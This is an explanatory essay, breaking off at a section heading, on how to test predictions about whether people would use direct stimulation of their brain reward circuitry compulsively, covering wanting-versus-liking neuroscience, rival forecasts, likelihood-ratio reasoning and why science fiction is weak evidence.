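# How to Test Predictions About What People Would Do With Direct Control of Their Own Reward Circuitry

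## The prediction and the brain systems it concerns

Wireheading means stimulating one's own reward circuitry directly, usually with an electric current, rather than through the senses, as food, sex, music and company do. The reward circuitry is a set of connected brain regions that drive animals and people to seek rewards, learn from them and enjoy them. Rats have worked for such stimulation in laboratories since 1954, and a small number of patients have had electrodes in or near the same regions. Healthy people cannot buy a wireheading device, so we can only predict what they would do with one. Some writers expect that most people would do little besides use it, while others expect most people to refuse it or use it sparingly.

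### Two forecasts from much the same evidence

In *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (2018), Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, and David Denkenberger argue that wireheading is "not self-limiting". Appetite for food falls as the stomach fills, and a drug's effect weakens as the body builds tolerance. They argue that electrical current avoids tolerance because it acts on neurons directly, and that it could also damage the brain's ability to adjust its rewards to the body's needs. They predict that a user would seek ever stronger stimulation until they neglected work, children and self-care. As evidence, they cite rats that press a lever constantly for current, and monkeys given unlimited access to cocaine or amphetamines, most of which died within five days. They also cite a pain patient, described by Russell Portenoy and colleagues in 1986,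 who stimulated herself throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and family. They use the American opioid epidemic as an example of what happens at scale.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper's introduction repeats the story that the rats of 1954 pressed until they died, but a later section corrects it, explaining that the experimenters killed the animals for anatomical study. The monkeys and the opioid deaths concern drugs, and often overdose, which the two writers think pure wireheading would make less likely. They also grant that most people never try the hard drugs they could get, and that most would prefer a varied life to pressing a button. They therefore defend a narrower claim than "most people would do little else", namely that a cheap technology with no natural ceiling, arriving faster than society could adapt, could do enough damage to contribute to a collapse.

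Jessica Taylor's student essay *Wireheading* (2012) forecast nearly the opposite. She expected wireheading to be popular if it were safe, legal and cheap, but she did not expect most forms of it to be used compulsively, and she thought it might even increase people's motivation to do other things. Her main evidence was a remark by Robert Heath, a psychiatrist who put electrodes in the brains of severely ill patients in the 1950s, that people do not stimulate themselves constantly while feeling good. She also compared wireheading to hypomania, a mild form of mania in which people tend to be happier, more creative and more driven than usual. She treated Portenoy's patient as an exception because the woman had a history of addiction and a device meant to treat pain.

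Heath's remark is a doctor's summary of his own patients, and it reached Taylor through a popular book. The problem with the hypomania comparison is that hypomanic people have no button to press. Their energy may show what a raised mood does, but very little about what happens when each press brings its own reward.

Taylor, like Turchin and Denkenberger, believes that stimulation causes no tolerance, but they disagree about whether people would settle at a comfortable level. Taylor argues that a person whose happiness does not wear off has no need to chase more of it, while Turchin and Denkenberger argue that without tolerance nothing would ever stop the chase. Neither essay offers long-term data for the shared assumption. Portenoy's patient repeatedly tampered with her stimulator to get a stronger current, which need not mean tolerance but hardly suggests that she had settled at a comfortable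 level.

Other people make predictions by asking what they themselves would do. In 2011 a user called muflax asked LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, for a good reason not to wirehead. Turchin and Denkenberger list the post, "Why No Wireheading?", among the philosophical writings in favour of the practice. Muflax meant the strong version, in which a device finds and stimulates all the reward circuitry. Most of those who replied did not want it. One called it death, because nothing a person did on the device would ever again affect the world. Another preferred control to pleasure. But one commenter expected to be content to stay on the device for life once given access, and still preferred to refuse and go on making art, whether because of that expectation or despite it. That answer is compatible with both forecasts, since the commenter would turn down the offer but expected not to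 want to stop after accepting it.

### What wireheading is not

Taylor traces the word "wireheading" to Larry Niven's science fiction, while Turchin and Denkenberger tie it to the early rat experiments. Both essays use the word broadly. The 2018 paper discusses chemicals, magnetic fields, computer games and social networks as ways of hacking reward, then uses evidence about one of them as evidence about the others.

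Drug taking is the closest comparison to direct control of the reward circuitry. Heroin acts on that circuitry, but it travels in the blood and so also reaches many other areas, including the centres that control breathing, which is largely how it kills. An electrode acts on the tissue around its tip. The death rate among heroin users is therefore a poor guide to the dangers of a button that activates an electrode, although their inability to stop may be a better guide to how strongly people would want to keep pressing it.

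Living in a simulated world is less like wireheading. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies any experiences its user likes while cutting them off from reality, gives the user simulated events to be happy about. A wirehead gets the happiness, or whatever the current produces, without experiencing any such events. People who dislike one of these may not mind the other.

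Wireheading is most easily confused with raising one's baseline mood. Psychologists call the level to which a person's mood tends to return after good or bad news a happiness set point, and Taylor thinks of constant wireheading as raising it. Someone with a high set point still enjoys a good dinner and still minds a stubbed toe. An implant that runs in the background all day rewards no particular action, while one that fires only when its owner presses a button rewards pressing the button. Taylor's optimism fits the background implant best, though she also imagines a remote control with a slider. Turchin and Denkenberger's fear fits the button, so each forecast could be right about its own device. This report uses "wireheading" only for stimulation that the user triggers or adjusts.

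### The circuitry

Most of the detailed knowledge of the brain's reward circuitry comes from rodents, in which researchers can destroy, drug or stimulate small areas of the brain. Neurons in and around the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain, release dopamine, a chemical messenger. They send long fibres forward to the nucleus accumbens, deep in the front of the brain, and to other areas including the prefrontal cortex. Many of these fibres run through the medial forebrain bundle, a bundle of nerve fibres that passes the hypothalamus. Rats will work for electrical current at many points along this path, and they will work for less current in the bundle than in other parts of the system. Stimulating the bundle can trigger surges of dopamine in the accumbens, according to *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015).

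By the mid-1990s, Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues had collected much of the evidence against the idea that dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical. Roy Wise, a neuroscientist, had proposed roughly that idea in 1980, and textbooks adopted it, but by the mid-1990s he no longer believed it.

The sites that amplify pleasure, which Berridge's group calls hedonic hotspots, are tiny. The one in the rat's nucleus accumbens takes up about a cubic millimetre, a tenth of the whole structure. If size scales with the brain, a human hotspot would fill about a cubic centimetre. The accumbens hotspot responds to opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine and the brain's own equivalents. Another hotspot lies in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the accumbens. Rats with damage there react to sugar with disgust. Blocking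 the opioid signal in either hotspot prevents stimulation of the other from increasing the positive reaction to sugar. There are further hotspots in the cortex and brainstem, and *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026) reports one in a region just below the accumbens that handles smell.

Berridge's 2018 review, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, describes the circuit for pleasure as small and fragile and the system for desire as large and robust. It suggests that this is one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. Most of the mapping comes from Berridge's own laboratory, which is a reason for some caution. Another group, Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues (2026), reports a hotspot towards the front of the same structure, the nucleus accumbens shell, in mice in *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot*.

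### Wanting without liking

This report uses three terms with separate meanings. Reinforcement is an increase in a behaviour caused by its consequences, whether or not they are pleasant. Wanting is the motivational pull towards a reward. Liking is the pleasure felt when the reward arrives. In ordinary life these rise and fall together, so the word "reward" usually covers all three.

A drug can reinforce a person's behavior even when the person reports no pleasure from it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment in which cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug and another for salt water. The users felt nothing from either and told the researchers that both were placebos, but they kept pressing the cocaine button more.

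Liking is hard to measure in rats, because a rat that runs to its food may only be showing that it wants the food. Berridge's group measures liking by facial reactions. Rats, monkeys and newborn babies all respond to a sweet taste with movements such as licking their lips, and to a bitter one with gapes. Researchers run sugar solution into the rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat doesn't have to seek it or choose to drink. They then go through the video frame by frame, count the tongue movements and paw licks, and compare them with the number of gapes and head shakes.

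After experimenters removed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine from the accumbens and neighbouring striatum of rats, the animals never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but their faces still showed normal liking when sugar was put in their mouths, as Robinson and Berridge report. These reactions were not a fixed reflex, because the same rats began to gape at the sweet taste after the experimenters trained them to associate it with illness.

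Raising dopamine had the opposite effect. Peciña and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, used mice with a mutation that left 70 per cent more dopamine than normal between their neurons. The mutants ate and drank more. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start box sooner, paused less and were harder to distract, but their facial reactions to the taste of sugar showed no more liking than those of ordinary mice. The mutants had had high dopamine all their lives and also learned the runway faster, so this experiment alone cannot rule out that better learning explains some of their eagerness.

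The most direct test for wireheading is a 1991 experiment that Berridge ran with Elliot Valenstein and later described with Kringelbach. Current through electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a classic site for self-stimulation, made rats eat at least four times as much as usual. The rats' facial reactions to sugar showed no increase in liking and, if anything, more disgust, which is evidence against the popular explanation that the current made food taste better. Berridge and Kringelbach accept that the current might still have produced some inner pleasure unrelated to food. After reviewing published accounts of human patients, they concluded that most so-called pleasure electrodes probably produced wanting and little else, while leaving open that some might do more.

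The effect of a brain chemical on wanting and liking depends as much on where it acts as on which chemical it is, so assigning wanting to dopamine and liking to opioids is too simple. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, a 2015 review, reports that an opioid drug tripled rats' liking for sugar in only one quadrant of the inner part of the accumbens shell, the outer layer of the nucleus accumbens. At every site in that inner part, including a rear zone where it reduced liking, the same drug at least doubled how much the rats ate.

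Rats' tongue movements show how rats react to sugar, but they are only indirect evidence about the pleasure people feel. The human results do point the same way. Drugs that suppress dopamine lower people's ratings of how much they want a reward but not of how much they like it, and Parkinson's patients, who have lost much of their dopamine, still rate milkshakes as highly as anyone. Dopamine's role in motivation is less certain. *Putting desire on a budget*, a 2012 paper, favours the view that dopamine governs how much effort an animal will make, but not which food it prefers when all the food is available without effort. If that is right, extra dopamine would have less to do with why someone presses a button that takes almost no effort, and the button's appeal would need some other explanation.

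*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 paper, argues that wanting normally follows the value of the reward, and that the two separate mostly when something artificially interferes with the dopamine system. This is a fair warning against explaining everyday choices by such a separation, but it doesn't rule one out in wireheads, who would be interfering with that system artificially.

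### Which device?

Scott Alexander concluded in *Are wireheads happy?* (2010) that someone could find a black-market brain surgeon and end up no happier, only desperate to keep the current on. His popular summary simplified the chemistry, but the main point has held up. "Control of one's own reward" could refer to several different devices, and people might treat them very differently.

If the implant raises only wanting, its owner might press the button all day. An observer would count this as support for the pessimistic forecast, but it would not show whether the owner enjoyed the stimulation. Even the owner might not know, since Berridge and Kringelbach suspect that people can mistake a surge of wanting for pleasure. Portenoy's patient begged her family to limit her access to the stimulator, and each time she soon demanded it back. She seems to have wanted it against her own judgement,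 but she also reported erotic pleasure, so her case does not isolate wanting. Extra wanting can also be directed at things other than the button, as it was at food in the 1991 rat study. Taylor hoped that happiness from a device would make people throw themselves into other pursuits, but if they did so, the cause could be craving instead.

An implant that raised only liking might go unused, because enjoying something is different from being motivated to start it. Alexander loved every minute of writing a novel but never got past the second chapter. It is unclear whether anyone could build such an implant now, since a single electrode stimulates everything around it, and the opioid sites are small and mixed in with circuitry for wanting. It is also unclear whether stimulating these sites would feel like anything by itself. Murata and Berridge saw no pleasure reactions after their injections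 until the animals received sugar, which suggests that the injections amplify the pleasure of food more than they produce pleasure on their own. However, rats come to prefer a place where they have received opioid injections into the accumbens hotspot, so something about the injection is rewarding. This preference cannot show whether the rats liked the injection or only wanted to return.

A realistic device would probably raise both liking and wanting, because opioid drugs that raise liking in the accumbens hotspot also raise wanting. Cocaine may be a model for it, since it raises dopamine and also seems to involve the brain's own opioids, which would explain why it feels good. Robinson and Berridge argue that in susceptible people, repeated use of such drugs makes the dopamine system more reactive for months or years, so that wanting grows while liking stays level or fades. Nobody has shown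 that electrode stimulation would do the same in healthy people. If it did, Taylor's prediction could be right for the first month with a device, and Turchin's could be right by the third year.

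## State the claim so that evidence can count for or against it

The claim that "people would wirehead" is compatible with almost any fact. A believer can cite a patient who could not stop pressing the stimulation button, and a sceptic can cite a forum user who said they would refuse the device, but neither example contradicts the other side. Anyone who wants to test the claim has to specify in advance the device, who gets it and for how long, what behaviour would count as wireheading, and how many of those people would have to show it.

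### The device, the people and the period

Forecasters should state whether they expect the current to raise wanting, liking or both, and whether they expect tolerance to develop. If tolerance develops, users might turn up the current to recover the old effect, or they might lose interest.

The controls matter as much as the current. Someone could set a dial in the morning and go to work, but they would have to keep pressing a button. The device may also have a maximum strength or a lock-out, which is a minimum wait between doses like the one on hospital pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers. Reversibility covers both whether a surgeon can remove the implant, which a company could guarantee, and whether the owner's wants then go back to what they were, which it could not.

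Small details of a scenario can decide how someone answers. In the *why no wireheading* discussion, one commenter objected to a simulated better life partly because it involved memory loss and cut users off from real people, but called the memory loss trivially fixable and thought that linking the machines together would fix the isolation. It would be a mistake to count this person as a vote against wireheading, because the objections concern a simulator and an upgrade might remove some of them.

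"People" is too vague as well. If Heath was right that his patients did not stimulate themselves constantly while feeling good, mood should be one of the better predictors of use. Someone who lives alone in chronic pain has less to lose than someone with children at home and a job they like, and may get relief from the current as well as pleasure. The other options on offer matter too. In *AGI and Wireheading*, a discussion on the forum of Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex to build AI, one participant said that if they had a machine for editing their own brain, they would try to become more the kind of person they wanted to be rather than turn pleasure up to infinity, unless they were too scared to use the machine at all. A study that offered only a pleasure button might record this person as someone who would refuse any brain stimulation.

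Once the author has fixed the period and the share, the claim might look like this:

> Researchers offer 1,000 healthy adults, all employed and none depressed, a free, removable implant that raises both wanting and liking. It has a button, a fixed maximum, no lock-out and an effect that does not fade. Two years later, more than half of the 1,000 are using it for at least eight waking hours a day.

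The thresholds are arbitrary, but a result could now prove the claim wrong. Nobody is likely to run this trial soon, but we can still ask whether a given existing study makes such a result more or less probable.

### Four outcomes and a formula

Forecasts about wireheading tend to conflate four outcomes. Uptake is the share of people offered a device who choose to try it. Continued use means using the device at a stated rate after the trial. Loss of control means continuing despite serious harm or despite wanting to stop or cut down. Endorsement means approving of one's own use on reflection.

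Heavy use alone does not show loss of control, since someone may press a button for hours, harm nobody and have no wish to stop. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh similarly define addiction partly by an inability to limit intake, and describe a transition from occasional, controlled use to loss of control. The symptom counts used in diagnosis are a less suitable model because they include tolerance and withdrawal. Doctors grade a substance addiction as mild, moderate or severe at about two, four and six symptoms, according to a 2025 lecture at the University of Edinburgh. A patient on prescribed painkillers can have both tolerance and withdrawal and still be in control. A wirehead might be unable to stop without showing either symptom. A study of wireheading would do better to record harm and failed attempts to stop directly.

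Endorsement is the hardest of the four to measure, because the answer may depend on when someone asks. A user who approves while the current is on may be reporting its effect. Asking after a month without stimulation helps, but a month of craving could also distort the answer.

The first three outcomes form a chain:

> share losing control = uptake × share of triers who continue × share of continuers who lose control

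Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people try the device, 75% of those who try it continue, and 80% of those who continue lose control. Then 60% of users lose control (0.75 × 0.80), which is 18% of everyone offered the device (0.30 × 0.60). An optimist who predicted that most people would refuse the device would be right, and so would a pessimist who predicted that most users would lose control, because the first prediction is about everyone offered the device and the second is only about those who try it. The same 18% would also result if 90% of people tried the device and a fifth of them lost control. Researchers could distinguish these two situations by counting how many people tried the device, but not by counting only how many lost control.

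The multiplication works only if all three shares describe the same people, device and period. A forecaster who takes uptake from a survey of students and loss of control from a group of pain patients gets a figure that describes neither group. It would also be wrong to apply the 60% to the people who refused, because those who accept may be unusually reckless or unhappy. If the other 70% later tried the device and only a fifth of them lost control, the total would be 32% of everyone rather than 60%.

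The period a claim covers can change the result even more. "Most people would refuse" usually describes a single offer, but a device on sale is on offer every day. If 30% of the people who had not yet tried it did so each year, 83% would have tried it after five years. If 60% of those users lost control, they would make up about half of the population. A constant 30% is probably too high, since the people still refusing in the fifth year are likely to be the most determined. However, someone can refuse a hundred times and accept once, so the result also depends heavily on how much that one acceptance changes them.

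### Before and after the first press

Much of the argument about this comes from researchers who study how AI systems learn and use people as an example. One of them, Steven Byrnes, distinguishes a weak wireheading drive from a strong one. Someone with the weak drive wants more of the reward signal in their brain, other things being equal, while someone with the strong drive would do anything to get it. Byrnes treats the drive as roughly the wish to feel good, and concludes that almost everyone has the weak version but almost nobody has the strong one.

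His explanation is based on credit assignment, the process by which the brain attaches value to whatever a person was thinking about when a reward arrived. By adulthood, the brain has attached value to friends, work, cake and many other things. A strong drive would require it to have attached value only to feeling good.

This seems right, but "would do anything" is an extreme standard, so showing that people lack a drive that strong does not show that they would use a button sparingly. Someone with only a weak drive might still spend every evening on a device if they had nothing they liked better to do.

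Alex Turner, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes behaviour but usually doesn't become the goal. For example, someone goes for pizza with friends, and the taste triggers reward in the brain. That strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" or "the shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so the person comes to care mostly about friends and pizza. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises a wider theory by Turner and Quintin Pope and gives a similar example. Reward from a friend's smile strengthens whatever led to it, such as telling a joke, and over time the person comes to value friendship.

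Turner thinks people usually don't wirehead because they can foresee that it would change what they care about. A person who cares about dogs, for example, declines because wireheading would make them stop caring about dogs. Brian Tomasik (2014) similarly suggests that agents in general may avoid wireheading because it would fail by their current goals, though he calls the argument speculative.

Turner concedes in his footnotes that he thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. So pleasure does attract people directly, and the disagreement is about how strongly. The essay's main claims are about one family of machine-learning methods, so its remarks about people are conjecture.

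A rival explanation for refusals is that people do pursue reward but estimate it crudely. When they imagine the device, the thought of an abandoned family is so vivid and unpleasant that it outweighs the pleasure they expect. Both explanations predict that a parent would refuse. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by promising parents that someone else would look after the family well. If the rival explanation is correct, many of the refusals should disappear. If Turner is correct, parents who want to bring up their children themselves should still refuse.

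All of this describes people who have never pressed the button. A participant in *AGI and Wireheading* argues that the first press changes the situation. The basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, learn which patterns of thought have come before a reward. In someone who has never wireheaded, the thought "I am going to wirehead" has never come before one, so it has little pull. Even if the person knows that the device would feel wonderful, that knowledge produces only a weak drive, which concern for their family can outweigh. After one press, the thought has come before an enormous reward, and the basal ganglia start constantly pushing it into the person's mind. The participant imagines parents horrified at the idea of neglecting their family to wirehead, and addicted wireheads just as horrified at the idea of stopping to have a family.

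Byrnes makes the same point about cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him intense feelings, but imagining it leaves him almost unmoved. He observes that people become addicted by taking cocaine, not by reading about it. If this is right, it hardly matters whether the first press comes from curiosity, a doctor's instruction, or a wish to wirehead.

This account may exaggerate the effect of a single press. The Edinburgh slides allow for a stage of occasional, controlled use, which would be hard to explain if one dose were always enough. Information can also change what people want without any new experience. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx gives the example of wanting a donut, reading "600 calories" and wanting it less. A friend's enthusiastic report about an implant might instead strengthen a want.

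Researchers could test whether the first press is decisive by asking volunteers how much they want a session before their first one, just after it, and after many more. If it is decisive, most of the change should appear just after the first session. If the desire builds slowly, users or the people around them would have time to notice.

Long use may change how people learn as well as what they want. Anna Konova and her colleagues reported evidence in *Neuron* that people with chronic cocaine-use disorder may struggle to learn from the results of their actions, according to Rutgers' *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles to Evaluate Which Behaviors Will Be Rewarding*. A wirehead with the same difficulty might be slow to learn that things were going badly. But the finding concerns people who already had the disorder, so by itself it cannot show whether the difficulty came before or after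 the cocaine use.

A refusal from someone who has never used a device is evidence about whether people would accept one. It is much weaker evidence about what that person would do after accepting, even if they predict their own cravings accurately.

### Are food and drugs partial wireheading?

Many people overeat or take drugs, which seems to count against the claim that people pursue friends and dogs more than reward. Modern food looks like a weak form of wireheading. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) of *The Hungry Brain* explains that extremely rewarding food makes the brain relax its normal limits on eating. Some people travel abroad for easier access to drugs, and some give up nearly everything else for them.

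The usual reply is that most people don't organise their lives around delicious food, and many care little about it, so reward can be a real motive without being the main one. This is a good answer to the claim that people have the strong drive, but it is weaker evidence that they would use a reward button in moderation. People stop eating partly because they get full, and many avoid drugs because drugs are illegal, dangerous and frowned on. Another participant in the Numenta discussion suggested that people recoil from wireheading because social experience has taught them to see it as shameful. A safe, legal and respectable implant would remove most of these restraints, so people may be less moderate with it than they are with food and drugs.

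Obesity also does not support the extreme forecast that people would do little else, since people can gain a great deal of weight while holding jobs and raising children. It may be a better model for a milder failure, in which people use a device more than they would like but otherwise live normally. Many people buy diet books and keep overeating, continuing a behavior they do not endorse.

Alexander also describes the buffet effect, in which people eat more when offered a variety of foods than when offered only one. If stimulation works in a similar way, which nobody has shown, an implant with several settings would be harder to stop using than one that produced a single sensation.

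### How far a finding should move the forecast

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds, so evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic it is.

Suppose that either 60% of users lose control or only 5% do, and that a forecaster initially gives the 60% claim a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A researcher picks one user at random from a clinic's records and finds that she has lost control. This result is 12 times as probable under the 60% claim as under the 5% claim (0.60 ÷ 0.05), so the odds become 3 to 1 and the probability rises to 75%.

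Now suppose the clinic had 100 users and its doctors wrote up one of them because she had lost control. Even if the true rate were 5%, the chance of finding at least one such patient among 100 would be over 99%. The likelihood ratio is barely above 1, so the forecaster should stay at about 20%. The patient's story is the same as in the previous case, but it is weaker evidence because of how she was selected.

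Transfer is how far a finding from one group and setting applies to the people and device in the prediction. Poor transfer moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Suppose the prediction is about healthy people, and there is an even chance that patients resemble them. Suppose also that, if they don't, a randomly chosen patient has a 30% chance of losing control whichever claim is true. The probability that she loses control is then 45% under the first claim and 17.5% under the second, so the ratio falls from 12 to about 2.6.

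Evidence can also transfer well for one outcome and be useless for another. Rat experiments may show how hard an animal will work to keep receiving stimulation, but they provide no evidence about uptake, because the rats did not choose to have electrodes implanted, and they cannot provide any about endorsement.

Four questions help in judging both the likelihood ratio and the transfer of any piece of evidence:

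- Who was studied? Illness, age, mood and past drug use could all affect how someone responds to a device, and an imagined user is weaker evidence than a real one.
- What did they control? Pressing a button is different from receiving current on a doctor's schedule, and a strict lock-out can make anyone look moderate.
- What else could they choose? Constant use means less when there was nothing else to do, and refusal means less when the subject could get relief some other way.
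- Who is missing from the sample? A clinic that treats addiction rarely meets people who tried a drug once and got bored, and a study of people who accepted an implant has left out everyone who refused one.

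## Why stories about life after the singularity are weak evidence

Stories set after the singularity are weak evidence about wireheading because every user in them is imaginary, and writers disagree about what the users would do. The singularity is a hypothetical point in the future when machines much more intelligent than people begin to change the world faster than people can predict. Characters in stories set after it can often have any experience or mood they like, so readers may take the stories as a preview of wireheading. Older science fiction about pleasure can be misread in the same way, and it is weak evidence for the same reasons.

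### Five authors, five answers

In Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969), Owen Jennison turns up dead in a locked Los Angeles apartment with the power supply for a brain implant plugged into his head. He has apparently starved while stimulating his pleasure centre. In the wider series, wireheads usually die from neglecting their basic needs, and Louis Wu is the only one Niven shows recovering.

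Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) shows moderate use, loss of control and refusal in a single novel, though with a drug, soma, instead of an electrode. The state rations soma, and most citizens take it to escape their worries and still turn up for work. Linda takes it constantly and dies. Her son John hates it and tries to throw away a whole delivery.

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, people live in a rich society run by mostly benevolent machines and have glands that release drugs into their blood on command. They use the glands freely and still pursue games, travel and love affairs. In Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), a man called Peer, who exists as software, rewrites his own interests. He spends decades contentedly making table legs, until a program he has set up gives him a new passion. In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2002), a computer grants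 people almost any wish. Caroline, the main character, could have endless pleasure, but she has herself killed in painful and elaborate ways for sport and comes to want the computer's world undone.

A forecaster who cites only one of these books determines the answer by which book they pick. Some of the books are also hard to score. For example, Peer does little except make table legs, which fits the pessimistic forecast, but he chose to be someone who would enjoy it.

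### Trouble makes a better plot

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, made the general objection in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning. Such an extinction may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an invasion, but it would be dull to watch.

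A realistic story about wireheading could also be dull. Perhaps most people would try the device and then use it only occasionally, which would be hard to turn into a novel. Niven's novella is a locked-room mystery, so he needed a death that looked voluntary. The detective refuses to believe that his friend would become a wirehead and correctly suspects that someone murdered him. The victim had not chosen to use the device.

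A tragedy is weak evidence that most users would lose control, because tragedy sells whether or not that prediction is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an author who takes up the subject writes a tragedy with probability 0.80 if the prediction is true and 0.75 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.07, so a forecaster who started at even odds should move to about 52%.

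With the same numbers, the author writes something other than a tragedy with probability 0.20 if the prediction is true and 0.25 if it is false. The ratio of 0.8 lowers a 50% probability to about 44%. One story about contented users should therefore move the forecaster further than one tragedy, because the author gave up an easy plot to write it. By this reasoning, the Culture is better evidence than Niven's wireheads. I would not give this much weight, though, because Banks openly admired the society he had invented, and an author who wants a utopia will write contented users regardless of what real people would do.

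Adding more stories does not help much either. Ten independent tragedies would raise a 50% probability to about 66%, but the stories aren't independent, because science fiction writers read one another. Spider Robinson's *Mindkiller* (1982), in which a woman has tried to kill herself by permanent wireheading, came out more than a decade after Niven's novella.

### The author decides what happens

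Yudkowsky's second complaint is that a story can't express probabilities. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes and admit to not knowing, but a novelist has to pick one outcome and then add details to make it convincing. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

Yudkowsky once caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone had argued that connecting brains to computers would not raise intelligence much, citing Tunç Blumenthal, an advanced but not very powerful character in a Vernor Vinge novel. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised that Tunç did not exist, and that he could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to depict the character that way, for reasons that might have nothing to do with Vinge's best forecast.

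"Niven's wireheads starve" sounds like a finding about a group of people, but it describes one writer's choice. It is more accurate to write "Niven decided that his wireheads would starve." The number of wireheads in the series doesn't matter, because a single decision determined what happened to all of them. Fifty patients in a clinic would be better evidence, because they could behave in ways their doctors didn't expect.

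### One guess counted twice

An author's choice is evidence only because the author knows something about people. Some of that knowledge comes from introspection, with the author imagining what they would do with the device. A forecaster who also counts the author's introspection separately counts the same guess twice.

Suppose a novelist writes in an essay that they could never put down a device that controlled their own reward circuitry, and a forecaster gives this a likelihood ratio of 1.5. That raises a probability of 50% to 60%. The novelist then publishes a novel whose hero never puts the device down. If the forecaster applies another 1.5, the probability rises to 69%, although nobody has learned anything new. Given the essay, the ratio for the novel should be about 1.

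Forecasters can also count laboratory results twice. Niven's stories explain wireheading by referring to rats that pressed a lever for electric current, ignoring food, until they died, so a forecaster who cites both the rats and Niven is counting the same evidence twice. That account of the rats is also false, at least for the original rats of 1954.

Stories can also influence what readers predict. Someone who has read Niven and then imagines owning an implant may be partly remembering Owen Jennison, in which case their answer is not independent of the story.

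A novelist who grew up with an alcoholic parent, or who was addicted to heroin for years, could put accurate observations about compulsion into a story about an imaginary device. A forecaster should give those observations weight, but count them only once, as evidence about alcohol or heroin.

### Why stories persuade anyway

Stories are weak evidence, but experiments on imagination and memory suggest that they are harder to discount than readers might expect.

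*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested whether picturing an outcome makes it seem more likely. In the first experiment, held before the 1976 American presidential election, some of the 97 undergraduates imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated a Carter victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. The exercise taught the students nothing about the election, so the difference between the groups was error.

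The second experiment asked 93 undergraduates to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's season record. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the imagined event, which made no further difference. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

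The effect did not appear for the season record, so it may not be universal. The students were also judging familiar kinds of events that they had other information about. Wireheading is unfamiliar, and readers can spend hours with a novel's description of it, so the effect might be larger there, but these experiments do not show whether it is. Imagining an event can also change what people expect for themselves. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter reported in 1982 that people who imagined being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them.

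Stories can also teach people false information. *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) describes three experiments in which people read short stories containing information about the real world, some of it wrong, and took a general knowledge test after a short delay. They used information from the stories in their answers, including the wrong information, and did so more when they had read the stories repeatedly.

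The participants knew they were using the stories, but reading an answer in a story also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment. This happened even with wrong answers that people rarely gave unless they had read the story. Similarly, someone who is sure they have "always known" that wireheading rats starve themselves might have learned it from a laboratory report or from Niven, and their memory is a poor guide to which.

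Warnings do not seem to solve the problem. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), telling students that the stories contained errors did not reduce their reliance on the stories. Making the stories easier to read, which should have freed attention for spotting mistakes, did not help either. In a third experiment, students relied on the stories less but did not stop entirely.

The evidence is mixed on whether already knowing a fact protects readers from picking up errors about it in a story. *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors* (Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) reports that readers repeat errors even about well-known facts, such as the capital of Russia, though less often than errors about obscure ones. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) reports that participants picked up errors as readily when they had known the fact as when they had not. They did so even for some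 questions they had first answered correctly with the highest confidence.

People may not read fiction more sceptically than fact. In *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017) gave 1,742 people a short story labelled as based on either true or fictional events. The label made no difference to how they read it. This finding concerns reading behaviour, so it doesn't rule out that the readers believed the stories to different degrees afterwards.

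All of these memory experiments concern facts that someone can look up, but no encyclopedia could correct a belief about what most people would do with an implant. I suspect this makes the belief easier for a story to distort, but I know of no experiment that has tested this on wireheading.

### Haven't science fiction writers been good at prediction?

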